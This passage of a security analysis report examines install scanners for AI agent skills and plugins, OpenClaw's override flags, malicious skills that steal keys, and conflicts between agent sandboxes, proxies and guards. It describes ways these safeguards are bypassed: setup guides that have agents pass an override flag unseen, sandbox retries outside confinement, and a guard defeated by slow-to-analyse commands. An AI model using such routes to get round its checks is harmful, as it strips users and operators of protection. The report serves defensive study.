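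Xiong and Zhang found that 51% to 75% of flags were right, depending on the scanner. Their annotators marked 69 of the 180 skills as deserving review, and when more than a third of a sample deserves review, even a mediocre scanner will often be right. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the findings above.

The effect on users depends on how many flags become blocks. ClawHub's review rated 37.8% of skills suspicious and 0.3% malicious, and OpenClaw continues with an installation after a Review status, so most ClawHub flags probably don't stop anyone. The calculation applies more directly to stricter policies, such as a company rule that blocks any plugin with a high-severity finding. Under such a rule, users who chose plugins at random would meet about 37 false blocks for every correct one.

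### Adding more scanners

A plugin may have to pass several scanners. Suppose there are three like the one above, any of which can block a plugin, and their errors are independent. A harmless plugin passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so 27% of harmless plugins get blocked. On the registry of 10,000, that means about 2,700 false blocks. The three scanners would catch practically all 30 malicious plugins, but only 1.1% of the blocked plugins would be malicious.

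The three scanners together would block between 10% of harmless plugins, the same as one scanner, if their false alarms always coincided, and 30% if they never did. Correlated scanners inconvenience fewer people, but they may also miss the same malicious plugins, in which case three scanners would catch no more than one.

The ClawHub scanners flagged skills almost independently of one another. If they were fully independent, their separate flag rates would predict at least one flag on 55.8% of skills, and Koc and colleagues found 52.8%. Several scanners may flag a legitimate guard more often than they flag the average skill, because the same pattern list or process-starting call can trigger more than one of them.

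The ClawHub data suggest that requiring two of the three scanners to agree before blocking a plugin would miss most malicious skills. If the scanners' errors were independent, the rule would cut false blocks to 2.8% and still catch 97% of malicious plugins. But of the 206 skills that the final review rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150, static analysis 26 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag from any of them. Those 190 flags were spread over 156 skills, so at most 34 skills can have had two or more, and the rule would have let through at least 172 of the 206. The labels are automated and some may be wrong, but only a very large number of errors would change this conclusion.

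### One library checks its critical findings

The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* publish the scan results for their whole library. The scan of 27 July 2026 covered 154 skills and produced 817 findings, 33 of them critical. The maintainers examined the critical findings and concluded that none was a real problem.

Their conclusion covers only those 33. By 24 August the library had grown to 163 skills and the scan to 988 findings, 34 of them critical. The maintainers had not yet triaged the new report, but much of it seems unlikely to reveal an attack. The three rules that mistake a skill's use of its own API key for theft produced 28 of the 34 critical findings. Another 449 findings concerned combinations of skills, most often flagged because their descriptions complement each other. The scanner rated 147 of the 163 skills safe, so a user would be warned about fewer skills than one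 might expect from 988 findings.

The maintainers were judging their own work, and an outside reviewer might have upheld some of the 33, although they did fix the data-exfiltration finding, which suggests they weren't dismissing everything. Reviewing findings also takes labour, and even this library, with active maintainers and about six findings per skill, had left most of its findings unexamined.

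### Malicious skills that scanners missed

Besides raising false alarms, scanners miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a new detector that flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Among them were 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that already claimed to scan their contents.

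Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, confirmed 131 malicious skills on public marketplaces. One was presented as a secure backup for credentials but uploaded the user's private key files. Another offered stock analysis but sent every request through a server the attacker controlled. When the researchers compared scanners on 65 malicious skills, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. They chose the 65 from skills their own method had flagged, which favours that method, but the existing scanners still missed dozens of skills that human reviewers judged malicious.

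Scanners miss some attacks for simple reasons. When Yang, Ying and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner with a language model enabled, neither the scanner's rules nor the model detected the attack in 66 cases. In 39 of these, the scanner had left the skill's instructions out of the model's input because they were too long.

Scanners that raise few false alarms tend to miss the most malware. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones, while Snyk's scanner wrongly flagged 82 and caught 28.7%. The most balanced scanner caught 86.6% but wrongly flagged 620 harmless skills. A registry could block fewer legitimate guards by raising its threshold for blocking, but it would let more malware through unless the scanner also became better at telling guards from malware.

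### No measured rate for guardrails

No published study appears to have measured how often install scanners block legitimate guardrails. The closest figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which found that 4 of the 8 false positives in its validation set were legitimate security tools. Excluding security and red-team skills (tools for attacking a system to test it) raised the share of correct flags from 86.7% to 90.6%.

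Other studies had similar results. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills with static rules, and manual inspection found that the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and penetration-testing skills. Several of the 27 confirmed false alarms in Etteib and colleagues' study came from defensive skills that warn users about malware, and others came from test files for secret scanners, which contained fake passwords.

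These studies measure how many false alarms involve security tools, which doesn't show how often scanners falsely flag security tools. Four false positives would be a rate of 80% among 5 harmless security tools, but 1% among 400. The ramimac.me benchmark has the same limitation. "Security tool" is also a much broader category than "guardrail". It includes penetration-testing skills, which contain working attacks that a guardrail doesn't need.

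The larger studies don't show how often scanners wrongly flag security tools. Holzbauer and colleagues kept these tools out of their suspicious group and didn't report how often scanners had flagged them. Yang, Ying and colleagues removed every skill they considered risky or suspicious from their test, which may have excluded legitimate guards with carelessly written installers.

Scanners probably block guards more often than they block ordinary harmless skills, since guards contain more of what the rules match, but how much more often is unknown. A study to measure this wouldn't need to be huge. It could collect guards that reviewers had confirmed as honest and run them through the scanners at the settings people use. With a random sample of 100 guards, a measured block rate of 50% would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

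## What happened to one override flag in OpenClaw

For about two months in 2026, OpenClaw users could override the built-in scanner and install a blocked plugin by adding `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install` to the install command. OpenClaw's release notes and manuals record most of the flag's change from an emergency measure to a standard step in a setup guide.

| Version | Effect of a critical finding | Effect of the flag |
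|---|---|---|
| February 2026 until 2026.3.31 | A warning, after which the installation continued | None needed |
| From 2026.3.31 (end of March) | A block | The installation continued |
| From 2026.6.2 (June) | The scanner no longer blocks; an optional policy decides | None |

### A scanner that only warned

OpenClaw introduced the scanner in February 2026. At first, neither a critical finding nor a crash stopped an installation, so an attacker could make the scanner fail or count on the user to ignore its warning, as CVE Reports' *GHSA-CWQ8-6F96-G3Q4* (2026) explains. A crash might have suited the attacker better, because a finding names a file and a line, while a failed scan looks like a technical problem and gives the user no information about the plugin.

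OSV lists the failed-scan weakness as CVE-2026-41377, in an entry published on 28 April, four weeks after the fix. The entry rates the effects on confidentiality and integrity as low, but CVE Reports scores the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and gives its impact as arbitrary code execution. The higher score seems to reflect what a malicious plugin could do once installed, and the lower rating may reflect how much help the attacker needed from the user. CVE Reports says that a proof of concept existed, but that CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities didn't include the flaw.

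Version 2026.3.31 began blocking installation after a critical finding or a failed scan. OpenClaw (2026) listed this among the release's breaking changes and warned in the same sentence that plugins which used to install might now need "an explicit dangerous override such as `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`".

The fix did not affect plugins users had already installed. CVE Reports advised users to run OpenClaw's deep security audit and uninstall whatever it flagged. If the audit applied the same rules as the scanner, anyone who followed this advice would have removed the example guard.

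### What the flag could and couldn't do

OpenClaw's manual described the flag as a "break-glass option", or emergency override, for false positives. It overrode only critical findings from the built-in scanner. A failed scan still stopped the installation, even though the release notes had offered the flag in connection with both failed scans and critical findings. That limit makes sense because a user can look up a finding and decide that it is harmless, but a crashed scan produces no finding to judge. The flag also did not override blocks from a `before_install` hook, which a company could use to run its own scanner.

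Each use of the flag covered one install or update command. This is safer than a permanent setting in that the user has to decide again each time. But a legitimate plugin that starts processes will usually still do so in its next version. If the example guard's author publishes an update every two weeks, a user who installs them all has to pass the flag about 26 times a year for that one plugin, and the right decision is the same each time. If an attacker then takes over the author's account and adds code that steals credentials, the scanner may report a second critical finding, but the flag will let that through too.

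The manual's layout probably didn't help. The flag was listed among the ordinary install commands, between the option for pinning a plugin's version and the command for installing from a local folder. Both of those had a short explanatory comment, but the flag had none. The manual explained further down the page that the flag was for emergencies.

OpenClaw also tried to reduce false blocks by narrowing what the scanner checked. By about May, the scanner skipped common test files and folders unless a plugin declared one of them as an entry point. This helped guards whose tests contain sample attacks, but not guards whose working code starts a helper process.

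### Users looking for a narrower exception

One blocked plugin was openclaw-codex-app-server, which exists to start coding programs. According to Wu Long, adding the override flag made no difference, and a `--trust` flag mentioned in community guides didn't exist. Under the rules in OpenClaw's manual, the override should have worked, because the block came from a critical finding rather than a failed scan or a hook. A bug in one release would explain the failure. The manual uses this plugin in its example of an update command with the flag, so OpenClaw's developers evidently expected the combination to work.

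Wu Long's post is undated, but it must describe the period between the end of March and June, when the scanner could block an installation. This was an ordinary false block, not a control conflict, because the plugin isn't a guard.

Wu Long argues that an override should work as its name implies, and that the program should record each decision to trust a plugin. Both points are hard to dispute. The post's broader principle, "Every deny must have a documented allow", goes too far if it means that whoever installs a plugin should always be able to allow that plugin. They shouldn't be able to override a block on confirmed malware from the same command line.

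By 20 April, similar complaints had appeared in *Plugin Installation Blocked* (2026), a troubleshooting page that software compiled from community discussions. It lists apple-pim-cli and parcel-cli as legitimate plugins that the scanner blocked, and says users had no narrower way to permit them. The page is weak evidence because it is machine-written. It also recommends a `--consent` option that isn't among the install commands in OpenClaw's manual. Like the missing `--trust` flag, this suggests that users who wanted a narrower exception sometimes found options that didn't exist.

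### The flag enters setup guides

PrivateClaw is an OpenClaw plugin, and a separate skill guides people through installing it. ClawHub's *Privateclaw Plugin Setup* page includes a SkillSpector finding against that skill. The skill repeatedly tells users to install the plugin with the override flag and to keep the flag on every manual install. It neither warns users about what the flag does nor has them check whether they should trust the plugin.

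According to ClawHub's summary of the same review, the skill doesn't specify which version of the plugin to install. This makes the advice about the flag more dangerous. A user who has read one version's code might reasonably override a false block on that version, but a user who always passes the flag and installs the newest release is approving code that perhaps nobody has reviewed.

SkillSpector flags almost half of ClawHub's skills, so a flag from it usually means little. But this flag is about the wording of an instruction, which is easier to check than an author's intentions, and ClawHub's summary includes the same criticism. ClawHub otherwise found the skill consistent with its purpose, and all 65 antivirus engines passed it.

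A second skill, openclaw-reference, contains only documentation. It mentions that the flag can bypass the scan but doesn't explain when this would be acceptable. ClawHub's *openclaw-reference* page includes a SkillSpector warning that this normalises the flag. In fairness, OpenClaw's own list of commands did much the same.

Because both guides are skills, a language model may read them and carry out the instructions. The flag's alarming name is a warning to a person typing it, but if an agent adds the flag while following a setup guide, the user may never see the name. ClawHub advises users not to let an agent run the commands in openclaw-reference automatically. Neither review describes a case in which an agent installed something harmful this way.

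### An install policy replaces the scanner's blocks

OpenClaw stopped using the scanner to block installations in June, starting with a beta of version 2026.6.2. The install policy, whose rules are set by the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent), took over that job. OpenClaw's *2026.6.2* (2026) release notes attribute the change to pull request 89516 but give no reason for it. Complaints about false blocks are an obvious possible reason. The idea that OpenClaw retired the flag because users had come to rely on it too heavily would be a guess.

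OpenClaw still accepts the old flag but ignores it, so a user who follows the PrivateClaw guide today gains nothing by setting it and no longer disables anything.

OpenClaw's *Skills config*, in the edition for version 2026.6.9, explains how a policy works:

1. The operator writes a program that makes the decisions and tells OpenClaw where to find it.
2. When someone installs or updates an add-on, OpenClaw puts the files in a temporary location.
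3. It sends the program a description of the request, including the add-on's name, its source and the location of the files.
4. The program answers "allow" or "block".

If the program crashes, takes longer than ten seconds or gives an invalid answer, OpenClaw blocks the installation. When users update many add-ons at once, it applies the policy to each separately, so blocking one doesn't stop the others.

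OpenClaw supplies a short sample program that blocks plugins from local folders and allows everything else. An operator could write a more precise one that allows version 1.0.0 of the example guard from ClawHub and blocks every other plugin that starts processes. The program could also compare the files with a fingerprint taken when somebody reviewed them. This rule would permit one release of one plugin, whereas the old flag overrode every critical finding in whatever the user was installing.

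However, the policy is off by default, and the operator has to write or obtain the program. Without that program, no local scan checks the code of the example guard or of a plugin that steals credentials. For people who keep the default settings, OpenClaw has resolved the conflict between the controls by removing one of them.

ClawHub still checks what it distributes, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills there between February and May 2026 that hadn't been blocked. The old scanner might have missed them too, since it never read a skill's written instructions.

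### Installations that skipped the policy

The new system soon had a flaw too. OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026), published on 13 July, explains that OpenClaw's plugin install wrappers, the code around the installer, could skip the policy check. The flaw appeared in version 2026.6.5 and was fixed in 2026.6.9. It could let a less trusted part of the system do more than the operator had authorised, though the effects depended on the operator's setup.

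OSV rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10, which is medium severity. *CVE-2026-62193* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists a score of 4.9 under an older version of the scale. The danger is limited because an attacker would already have needed considerable privileges.

Users had less chance to notice this flaw than the earlier one. With CVE-2026-41377, they saw a warning when a scan failed and could have stopped. If OpenClaw skipped the policy check, the policy could not produce a warning. The flaw affected only operators who had set up a policy, and they had the most reason to believe it was protecting them.

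### Typed names and a new flag

OpenClaw later added a third answer, "warn", for cases that the operator wants a person to decide. According to a newer edition of OpenClaw's *Skills config*, OpenClaw prints the policy's reason and findings, and asks the user to type the plugin's name to continue. It then runs the policy again before installing anything. OpenClaw applies the same procedure to skills.

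A script that runs unattended can't type a name, so it can use `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` to approve all the warnings at once. OpenClaw re-evaluates each warning before going ahead. Some automatic installations have no way to ask for approval and remain blocked. The operator then has to run an equivalent command directly, if there is one, or change the policy to allow the request. A "block" is final even if the user passes the flag.

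The power to make exceptions has therefore moved from the person installing a plugin to the person who writes the policy. In a company, these may be different people, and a developer who disagrees with a block then has to persuade an administrator. On a personal machine, they are usually the same person, who can still allow any plugin by editing the policy. This takes longer than adding a flag, but it can exempt one plugin while keeping the usual rules for the others.

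OpenClaw also blocks an installation, without asking for approval, if the warning is too long to display, meaning that it exceeds 4,000 characters or contains more than 100 findings. This is sensible because nobody can review text that isn't on the screen, but it can block harmless guards. A policy that uses pattern matching will often report the most findings for the guards with the most detection patterns. If each finding takes 200 characters, 20 of them fill the warning, so OpenClaw would block a guard with 30 harmless matches but only warn about a credential stealer with one match. Operators can prevent this by having the policy combine similar findings, as OpenClaw suggests.

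A release in August tightened the rules further. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) notes, plugin installs now recheck the details they depend on, such as the publisher, version or artifact. If these no longer match, OpenClaw stops or prompts again instead of reusing the old authorization.

### Plenty of instructions, no count of overrides

None of these sources records how many people used `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`, how often they used it, or whether it ever let malware through. The PrivateClaw guide shows that at least one publisher routinely told users to override the scanner. Even a count of the guide's downloads wouldn't show how many users followed that instruction, because some readers will have ignored it or given up on the plugin. Those who did follow it may have been right to trust the plugin.

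It is also unclear how common such guides were. SkillSpector drew attention to two, but it didn't search a representative sample of setup instructions. Counting the public guides and installation scripts that include the flag would give a better estimate of how far the advice had spread. Calculating an override rate would require records of both blocks and overrides from users' machines.

The flag also worked for only about two months. That is long enough for people to copy it into guides and scripts, but short for establishing whether users had stopped reading the scanner's findings. The case therefore supports the first part of the causal chain, from false blocks to advice to override them, much better than the rest.

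### Whether the new flag could become routine

The acknowledgement flag is less likely to become routine than its predecessor because it has an effect only when an operator has enabled a policy that issues warnings. The operator can also stop a recurring false warning by changing the policy to allow that plugin, whereas users of the old scanner could only pass the flag again. Because a "block" is final, an operator can reserve it for findings that nobody should override.

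The main worry is unattended scripts. OpenClaw tells users to pass the flag only after reviewing the warning, but its documentation describes no check that they have. Suppose a company installs the newest release of the example guard on every new laptop, and its policy warns that the guard starts a helper process. An administrator reads the warning, correctly judges it harmless and adds the flag to the setup script. Six months later, an attacker publishes a release that also sends passwords to an unknown server. The policy issues a second warning, and the flag approves both. Running the policy again doesn't help, because it returns the same result. The company would have been safer if the script had requested a fixed version, or if the policy had allowed only the reviewed release and the script had omitted the flag.

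OpenClaw includes the new flag among its standard install examples without a comment, as with the old flag, although the example just above it has one. The new flag's name is also much milder. "Acknowledge" describes more accurately what the user is supposed to do, but it gives a person copying the command less reason to pause.

OpenClaw has also split overrides among several flags. Its commands for skills have included `--acknowledge-clawhub-risk`, and an unattended installation of an unfamiliar plugin from a code repository may now need `--force` to confirm the source, `--accept-capabilities` to accept what the plugin can do, and `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` if the install policy triggers a warning. Each flag permits less than a general override would, so a user who adds them one at a time has to consider each question separately, but a setup guide can still put all three in one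 line for users to paste.

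## Conflicts between sandboxes, runtime guards and update delays

A guard that passes every install check can still fail when it runs because another control on the machine may block something it needs, and sandboxes can fail for the same reason. Some of the conflicts below come from bug reports and vendors' troubleshooting advice. Others are only plausible: two products' documentation implies a conflict, but nobody appears to have reported it.

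### Ubuntu's limit on user namespaces

Many Linux sandboxes depend on *unprivileged user namespaces*, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary program act as administrator inside a confined environment while keeping only ordinary permissions outside it. A sandboxing program creates a namespace, uses its powers there to hide files and cut off the network, then starts the untrusted code inside. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, does this to limit what a hostile web page can reach. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex do it on Linux through a small program called bubblewrap (`bwrap`).

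Unprivileged user namespaces also help attackers, because they expose parts of the kernel that normally only an administrator can use. When Ubuntu announced a restriction for version 23.10, it cited a Google report in which 44% of observed exploits needed them. Administrators could already turn the feature off completely, but that broke desktop environments and container software. Ubuntu's restriction instead uses AppArmor, a Linux system for limiting individual programs, and lets a program create these namespaces only if it has an AppArmor profile that allows it.

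The profiles identify programs by their path. A program with no profile, or one in an unexpected folder, can't create a namespace, so it can't build its sandbox. Chrome's sandbox works when Chrome is in its usual folder, but fails in the builds that Chromium's developers compile for themselves. The GitLab bug report *unprivileged_userns profile interferes with Chromium sandbox* describes the same failure in ungoogled-chromium, a modified version of Chromium that had no profile.

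The path rule affected Codex in version 0.115.0, which began using its own copy of bubblewrap. Ubuntu's profile covered only `/usr/bin/bwrap`, so Codex's copy failed on machines where the system's copy worked. According to the change note in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), Codex now uses the system's bubblewrap if there is one, and otherwise uses its own copy and warns the user at startup.

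Ubuntu had good reason not to permit bubblewrap from the beginning, because an unrestricted exception for it would have effectively exempted every program. Bubblewrap can start any program inside a new namespace, as Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* points out. An AppArmor developer described a narrower profile on Launchpad that lets bubblewrap create a namespace but gives the programs it starts no administrator powers there. Ubuntu 25.04 includes such a profile, and users of 24.04 can install it with a few commands.

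Some users will have seen a much broader workaround first. Cursor, whose coding agent has its own sandbox, answered one bug report with a "quick fix" that turns off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine, though it also endorsed a workaround that keeps AppArmor on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends the bubblewrap profile and keeps the machine-wide command as a fallback. An apparently older edition offered only the machine-wide command.

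That command removes the restriction for every program, including any that an attacker runs. It lasts until the next restart, unless the user also saves it in a settings file. The loss of protection is limited. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes the feature as extra hardening and acknowledges that the security firm Qualys found three ways around it. Most Linux distributions already allow ordinary programs to create these namespaces. The narrow profile usually makes it unnecessary to choose between the restriction and the sandbox, but a user who had to choose would probably be safer running the agent in its sandbox without Ubuntu's restriction than keeping the restriction and running the agent with no sandbox, since a prompt injection doesn't need a kernel bug to delete files.

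Chromium's developers rank three options for their own builds. The machine-wide command is the easiest. A profile for the build folder is safer, although an attacker who can create a file named `chrome` in that folder can then bypass the restriction. An older sandbox helper that doesn't need user namespaces is the safest. People without administrator rights who can't install anything are left with `--no-sandbox`, which the developers warn against ever using on the open web. That flag is a poor fit for browsing agents because they may open pages that no person has chosen.

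### Sandboxes inside containers

A container can cause the same failure on any Linux distribution. *Running Codex CLI in Devcontainers and Docker Sandboxes* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that many container runtimes block new user namespaces by default. Even if bubblewrap can create a namespace, it can't mount a fresh `/proc`, the virtual folder where Linux lists running processes, inside an unprivileged container. The container blocks these operations because they could help a program escape, but the agent needs them to confine its own commands.

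According to Anthropic, how Claude Code handles a missing or blocked sandbox depends on its settings. If the user has turned the sandbox on but bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. If bubblewrap is present but the container blocks it, commands fail with an error, and the model may retry one outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt before the retry unless an existing rule allows the command, so a user who once allowed all `npm` commands might never see the prompt for them. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit when a dependency is missing, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents the retries.

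Users who want the agent to work in a container have three main options. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends securing the container and turning off the inner sandbox. Anthropic offers a weaker inner sandbox, and Vaughan's configuration loosens the container.

| Workaround | What changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the inner sandbox | Codex runs in `danger-full-access` mode | Commands can use anything in the container, including Codex's credentials |
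| Weaken the inner sandbox | Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting reuses the container's `/proc` | Commands can see information about other processes in the container |
| Loosen the container | The container gets the `SYS_ADMIN` privilege and loses its filter on system calls | Everything in the container has a better chance of escaping from it |

Loosening the container may be the worst of the three options, even though it keeps both layers in place. `SYS_ADMIN` covers a wide range of administrator operations, and the container grants it to other processes as well as bubblewrap. In Claude Code, for example, hooks and plugin helper processes run outside the inner sandbox, so only the loosened container would confine them.

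Vaughan also writes that Codex automatically falls back to full access when bubblewrap can't create a namespace. OpenAI describes startup warnings and failed commands instead, so the behaviour may have varied between versions. Anyone who relies on the inner sandbox should test it by asking the agent to write a file outside the project.

### When the container is enough

Turning off the inner sandbox is reasonable if the container already protects against the threat the inner sandbox was meant to stop. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's inner sandbox confines only shell commands, while a container also confines the file tools and hooks. Anthropic considers the inner sandbox insufficient by itself for unattended work.

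A container separates the agent from the host, while the sandbox inside it separates a command from the rest of the agent's environment. Some things worth protecting are inside the container, usually including the agent's own credentials. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal these credentials if Codex runs with full access inside the container, and advises using this arrangement only with trusted code.

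The project folder is another gap, because developers often mount it from the real machine so that the agent can edit it. The inner sandboxes of both Codex and Claude Code protect Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Without that protection, a malicious command in the container could add a hook to the project without breaking out, and the hook would run on the real machine the next time the developer committed code there.

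A team can sensibly drop the inner sandbox if the outer container is disposable, holds a fresh copy of the code and no long-lived credentials, and can reach only a short list of network addresses. Dropping it is less sensible if the container holds the developer's real project folder and cloud keys. A browser that visits unknown sites should nearly always keep its sandbox, because a container around the whole browser does not separate a hostile page from the user's logged-in sessions.

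### ClawGuard and the endpoint it needs

Some guards work only if the user loosens another control. Capsule Security's ClawGuard, which is unrelated to the two plugins of that name discussed earlier, uses a language model to rate the risk of each tool call from none to critical. Its hook sends the model the call and some of the session's context, and by default blocks calls rated high or critical.

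ClawGuard reaches the model through OpenClaw's *gateway*, the central process that connects the agent to its users and services. ClawGuard needs an HTTP endpoint that the gateway disables by default, so the first step in ClawHub's *ClawGuard* guide is to enable it. OpenClaw advises treating this endpoint as "full operator access" because a valid gateway token gives its holder the owner's powers. According to OpenClaw's *openai http api*, chat messages sent to the endpoint with such a token count as coming from the owner.

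The risk depends on who can reach the gateway. If it accepts only local connections on a laptop, an attacker would need to have the token and already be running code on the machine. If it accepts connections from outside, anyone with a leaked token could instruct the agent with an ordinary web request.

A less obvious risk is that the endpoint starts a normal agent run, with the gateway's usual permissions, instead of just querying a model. Text from a suspicious tool call, which an attacker may have written, could then become input to a second agent. Whether anyone could exploit this depends on how ClawGuard builds its requests, and no attack of this kind is known.

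Tightening the gateway can also break ClawGuard. If an administrator turns the endpoint off, ClawGuard's requests fail with a "405 Method Not Allowed" error. Changing the gateway's token can cause a different error, and in Docker an ordinary restart won't fix it because it doesn't reload environment variables. ClawHub's guide covers both problems under troubleshooting, so users have presumably encountered them. The guide also gives a 15-second limit for each check but doesn't specify whether the tool call goes ahead after an error or a timeout. An administrator would need to test that before relying on the guard.

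### DefenseClaw and other proxies

DefenseClaw is Cisco's security system for agents. Its OpenClaw plugin inspects the traffic between the agent and its language model by replacing the functions that OpenClaw uses for network requests. Cisco's *Plugin protocol* gives the steps:

1. The plugin intercepts a request and compares its destination with a list of model providers.
2. If the destination is on the list, the plugin changes the address to `127.0.0.1:4000`, where DefenseClaw's proxy listens.
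3. It adds the original address in a header, so that the proxy can reconstruct the request.
4. It passes the response back to the agent unchanged.

A separate hook sends every tool call to DefenseClaw's gateway for analysis. ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security* (2026), the registry's audit, says the plugin only logs threats until the user switches it to blocking. It also warns that the system can access prompts, responses and possibly the user's credentials for the model provider.

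OpenClaw also lets an operator reroute its network traffic through a filtering proxy. It suggests that the proxy block private addresses and *loopback* addresses, which lead back to the same machine. This helps stop an attacker from steering the agent towards internal services. OpenClaw's test for a correct setup includes checking that a request to a loopback address fails.

DefenseClaw's `127.0.0.1` is a loopback address, so if OpenClaw's routing handles a request after DefenseClaw has changed it, the operator's proxy may refuse it and the agent will lose access to its model. OpenClaw's *network proxy* describes the routing as fail-closed, so the request shouldn't bypass the proxy. If OpenClaw's routing handled the request first, the request would reach DefenseClaw, but DefenseClaw's proxy is a separate process and might forward it without using the operator's proxy.

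This collision is plausible but undocumented. It depends on which code is installed last and on whether OpenClaw exempts local addresses. A user who encountered it might turn off one of the two proxies, losing either the inspection of model traffic or the operator's limits on destinations. A narrower fix would exempt only DefenseClaw's local ports from OpenClaw's routing and, if DefenseClaw supports it, send DefenseClaw's outgoing traffic through the operator's proxy.

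Anthropic and OpenAI document related conflicts in their own products. A company can replace Claude Code's built-in sandbox proxy with one that inspects encrypted traffic, but Claude Code's domain lists, network approval prompts and check for local addresses stop applying to that traffic, so the new proxy has to do all the filtering. In Codex, turning off network access can prevent activity logs from reaching the company's monitoring server. OpenAI advises allowing network access to the logging address.

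Anthropic's advice for unattended work could also cut the example guard off from its author's server. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code, including hooks, inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. The runtime denies network access by default, so the user would have to allow the server's address.

### When a guard can't be reached

Guards differ in whether they fail open or closed by default. ClawHub's *OpenClaw SafeMode* describes a guard that blocks every tool call if its service is unreachable, unless the user changes this default. Codex's automatic reviewer, which can answer permission prompts for the user, also fails closed.

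An administrator can set DefenseClaw's fail mode to "closed", but Cisco's *Fail modes* describes a separate variable, `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY`, that makes its hooks block tools when the gateway is unreachable. An administrator who changes only the fail mode could wrongly believe that losing the gateway would stop the agent.

The case for failing open is strongest when outages are short. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 tool calls in a 40-hour week and its guard's server is down for ten minutes of that time. About 8 calls would go unchecked, which many users might accept to keep the agent working. If a new firewall rule blocks the server instead, all 2,000 calls go unchecked, and so do the next week's, because a control conflict doesn't end by itself the way most outages do.

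When a guard fails closed, the user discovers the conflict at the first command and has a reason to fix it, but also a reason to remove the guard. DefenseClaw has an emergency mode that turns off its proxy and, according to Cisco's *setup guardrail*, leaves the plugin installed. A user who turns on this mode to keep working could easily forget to turn it off.

Attackers may also be able to exploit a guard that fails open. For example, dcg-guard lets a command through when a check takes too long, so an attacker may be able to bypass it by writing a command that is slow to analyse.

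Whether a guard should fail open or closed depends partly on the other controls. A guard that checks commands inside a well-isolated, disposable container can fail open with fairly little risk, because the container still limits the damage. If the guard is the only check before an agent deletes files on a real machine, it should fail closed. A guard that fails open should also make its failure obvious. DefenseClaw's plugin checks its gateway every 60 seconds and warns the user when protection is down, so users should find out about a lasting conflict, though they could still miss a short gap.

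### Waiting periods and urgent patches

A *package manager* is a program that downloads the libraries other software needs. Some package managers can refuse any version published too recently, which gives researchers and registries time to find malware before most people install it. The same rule also delays versions that fix security holes.

pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, has a minimum-age check that imposes a waiting period on newly published packages, and this check obstructed OpenClaw's installer. In the notes for version 2026.5.12-beta.5, OpenClaw reports changing the installer to use the versions recorded in the project's own lockfile so that recently published dependencies would no longer trip the check. This isn't evidence that a waiting period has delayed an urgent patch, or that users turned the check off.

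An update delay could hold up a patch. Suppose the example guard uses a library to parse commands, and version 4.1.0 of that library has a flaw that lets a specially written command avoid the guard's checks.

| Day | Event | User with no delay | User with a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The library's author publishes 4.1.1 and announces the flaw | Installs 4.1.1 | Stays on 4.1.0 |
| 2 | Attackers start using the flaw | Mostly protected | Exposed |
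| 4 | The author publishes 4.1.2 because the first fix was incomplete | Installs 4.1.2, fully protected | Still exposed |
| 7 | The wait for 4.1.1 ends | No change | Installs 4.1.1, mostly protected |
| 11 | The wait for 4.1.2 ends | No change | Installs 4.1.2, fully protected |

The delay leaves the user exposed for five days and only partly protected for another four. But if version 4.1.1 had come from an attacker who had taken over the author's account, and the registry had removed it on day 1, the delay would have kept out malware that the user with no delay would have installed.

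An update delay of *d* days stops a malicious release if the registry removes it in fewer than *d* days. If attackers start exploiting a flaw *a* days after the patch appears, the delay adds *d* − *a* days of exposure, or none if *a* is greater than *d*. If registries removed nearly all malicious releases within two days, a three-day delay would protect users almost as well as a seven-day one, and it would cut the exposure in the example from five days to one.

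Delaying an update sometimes adds little risk. The public entry for OpenClaw's failed-scan weakness appeared four weeks after the fix, and a seven-day delay would have ended about three weeks before that. But the release notes had mentioned the change from the start, so an attentive attacker wouldn't have needed the entry.

An exemption can let an urgent patch through while keeping the delay for everything else. The pnpm setting `minimumReleaseAgeExclude` lists packages or specific versions that may skip the wait. Exempting the whole library would admit 4.1.1 on day 0, but also any malicious version an attacker published later. An entry for 4.1.1 alone admits only that release, which somebody has had a chance to check, and has no further effect after the seven days.

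Turning the delay off for a single installation also turns it off for the guard's dependencies. If the guard depends on 300 libraries and five of them have new versions that week, the package manager could install all five.

Exempting only the guard may not be enough. If a new version of the guard requires exactly version 4.1.1 of the library, the package manager will still block that version. The user then has to exempt both, along with any other new dependencies in the chain.

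Guards can avoid the waiting period for updates by downloading new detection patterns while they run. This protects users from a new attack within minutes, but nobody has a week to inspect the patterns first. The fake scanner SkillGuard disguised its payload as such an update. If a guard only compares the patterns with commands, a bad list can make it miss attacks or block harmless work, but this is much less dangerous than running downloaded code. New guard code should go through the waiting period like any other release, with an exemption for the exact version when a patch is urgent.

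## What repeated warnings do to attention

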